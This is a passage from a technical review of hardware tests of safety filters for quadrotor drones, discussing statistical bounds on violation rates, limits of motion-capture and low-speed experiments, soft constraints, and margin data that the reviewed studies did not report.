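The sample-size calculation for model errors also works for test flights. After n flights without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate p is:

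p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten flights, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so the bound is 25.9%. The bound falls slowly as the number of clean flights grows:

| Clean flights | Upper bound on the violation rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | The fourth-order filter |
| 5 | 45% | |
| 10 | 26% | Zhang and colleagues' moving obstacle |
| 60 | 4.9% | Zhang and colleagues' two easier layouts |
| 299 | 1% | |

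These bounds assume that flights are independent and conditions stay the same. Flights on one afternoon with the same drone and layout may share an error, so they provide less evidence than the table suggests.

A similar calculation applies when some flights fail. Zhang and colleagues recorded 4 failures in 120 flights, which gives an upper bound of about 7.5% on the failure rate for that mix of speeds and layouts. In the most cluttered layout at 7 m/s, 2 of 10 flights failed, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 51%.

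Confirming a low simulated failure rate on hardware takes many flights. The policy in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* entered obstacles at a rate of 0.44% in its training simulator. Showing with 95% confidence that its real rate is no higher would take about 680 real flights without an incursion.

The smallest margin in each flight is more informative than a pass or fail. In the three flights with the fourth-order filter, the lowest barrier values were 0.003, 0.030 and 0.056. All three are above zero, so the drone stayed within its limit, but the largest is about 18 times the smallest even though the reference path and obstacles were the same. With so much variation, a fourth flight could plausibly have gone below zero.

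### Sensing, speed and soft limits

Most of these flights avoided the sensing problems that a drone would have outside a laboratory. Motion capture tracked the drone in the IROS 2022 competition and in every study in the table except Zhang and colleagues'. Most of the controllers also received the obstacles' positions.

Another partial exception is *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. In one experiment, a Crazyflie detected obstacles with four laser range sensors and spun continuously to build a map, which updated 10 times a second. It avoided the obstacles even though the measurements were sparse and delayed, but a computer on the ground did the calculations.

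The drones also flew slowly in most of the studies. The canyon drone was almost hovering, and the policy that avoided virtual cylinders had a target speed of at most 1 m/s. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so success at 1 m/s is weak evidence of success at 5 m/s. Only Zhang and colleagues tested the same method at several speeds on hardware, and most of their failures were at the highest speed.

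Many of the controllers did not treat their limits as absolute. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened their limits, and the hovering drone was allowed some violations, up to a set amount. For the figure-eight flights, Qi and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the drone stays within a slightly enlarged safe set when there are disturbances. The backup controller used in the canyon was designed for flight without disturbances.

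A soft limit can still protect a drone if the limit is set far enough from the physical obstacle. In the laser-sensor study's tests on a ground robot, the barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero, meaning the robot had crossed its limit. It hit nothing because the team had enlarged the obstacles in the map. If a study does not report its violations, other engineers cannot use it to choose such a margin.

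### Unreported failures

Motion capture records the drone's position throughout a flight, so most of these teams could have calculated the missing figures from data they already had. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' tests, the largest distance from the centre in each flight would show whether the drone passed 0.95 m. A filter's log can also show how often it changed a command, how much slack it used and how often the model's error exceeded its bound. Without these figures, a lack of collisions is weak evidence that a drone kept its limits, as with ParallelCBF's test flights.

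*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trained policies to fly groups of three or five Crazyflies without a safety filter. In one tight layout, two drones touched in a central opening. The policy had sent them converging target positions, so the team could attribute the contact to the policy rather than to poor tracking. A more accurate simulator would not have fixed that fault, and the team could look for it in simulation before flying again.
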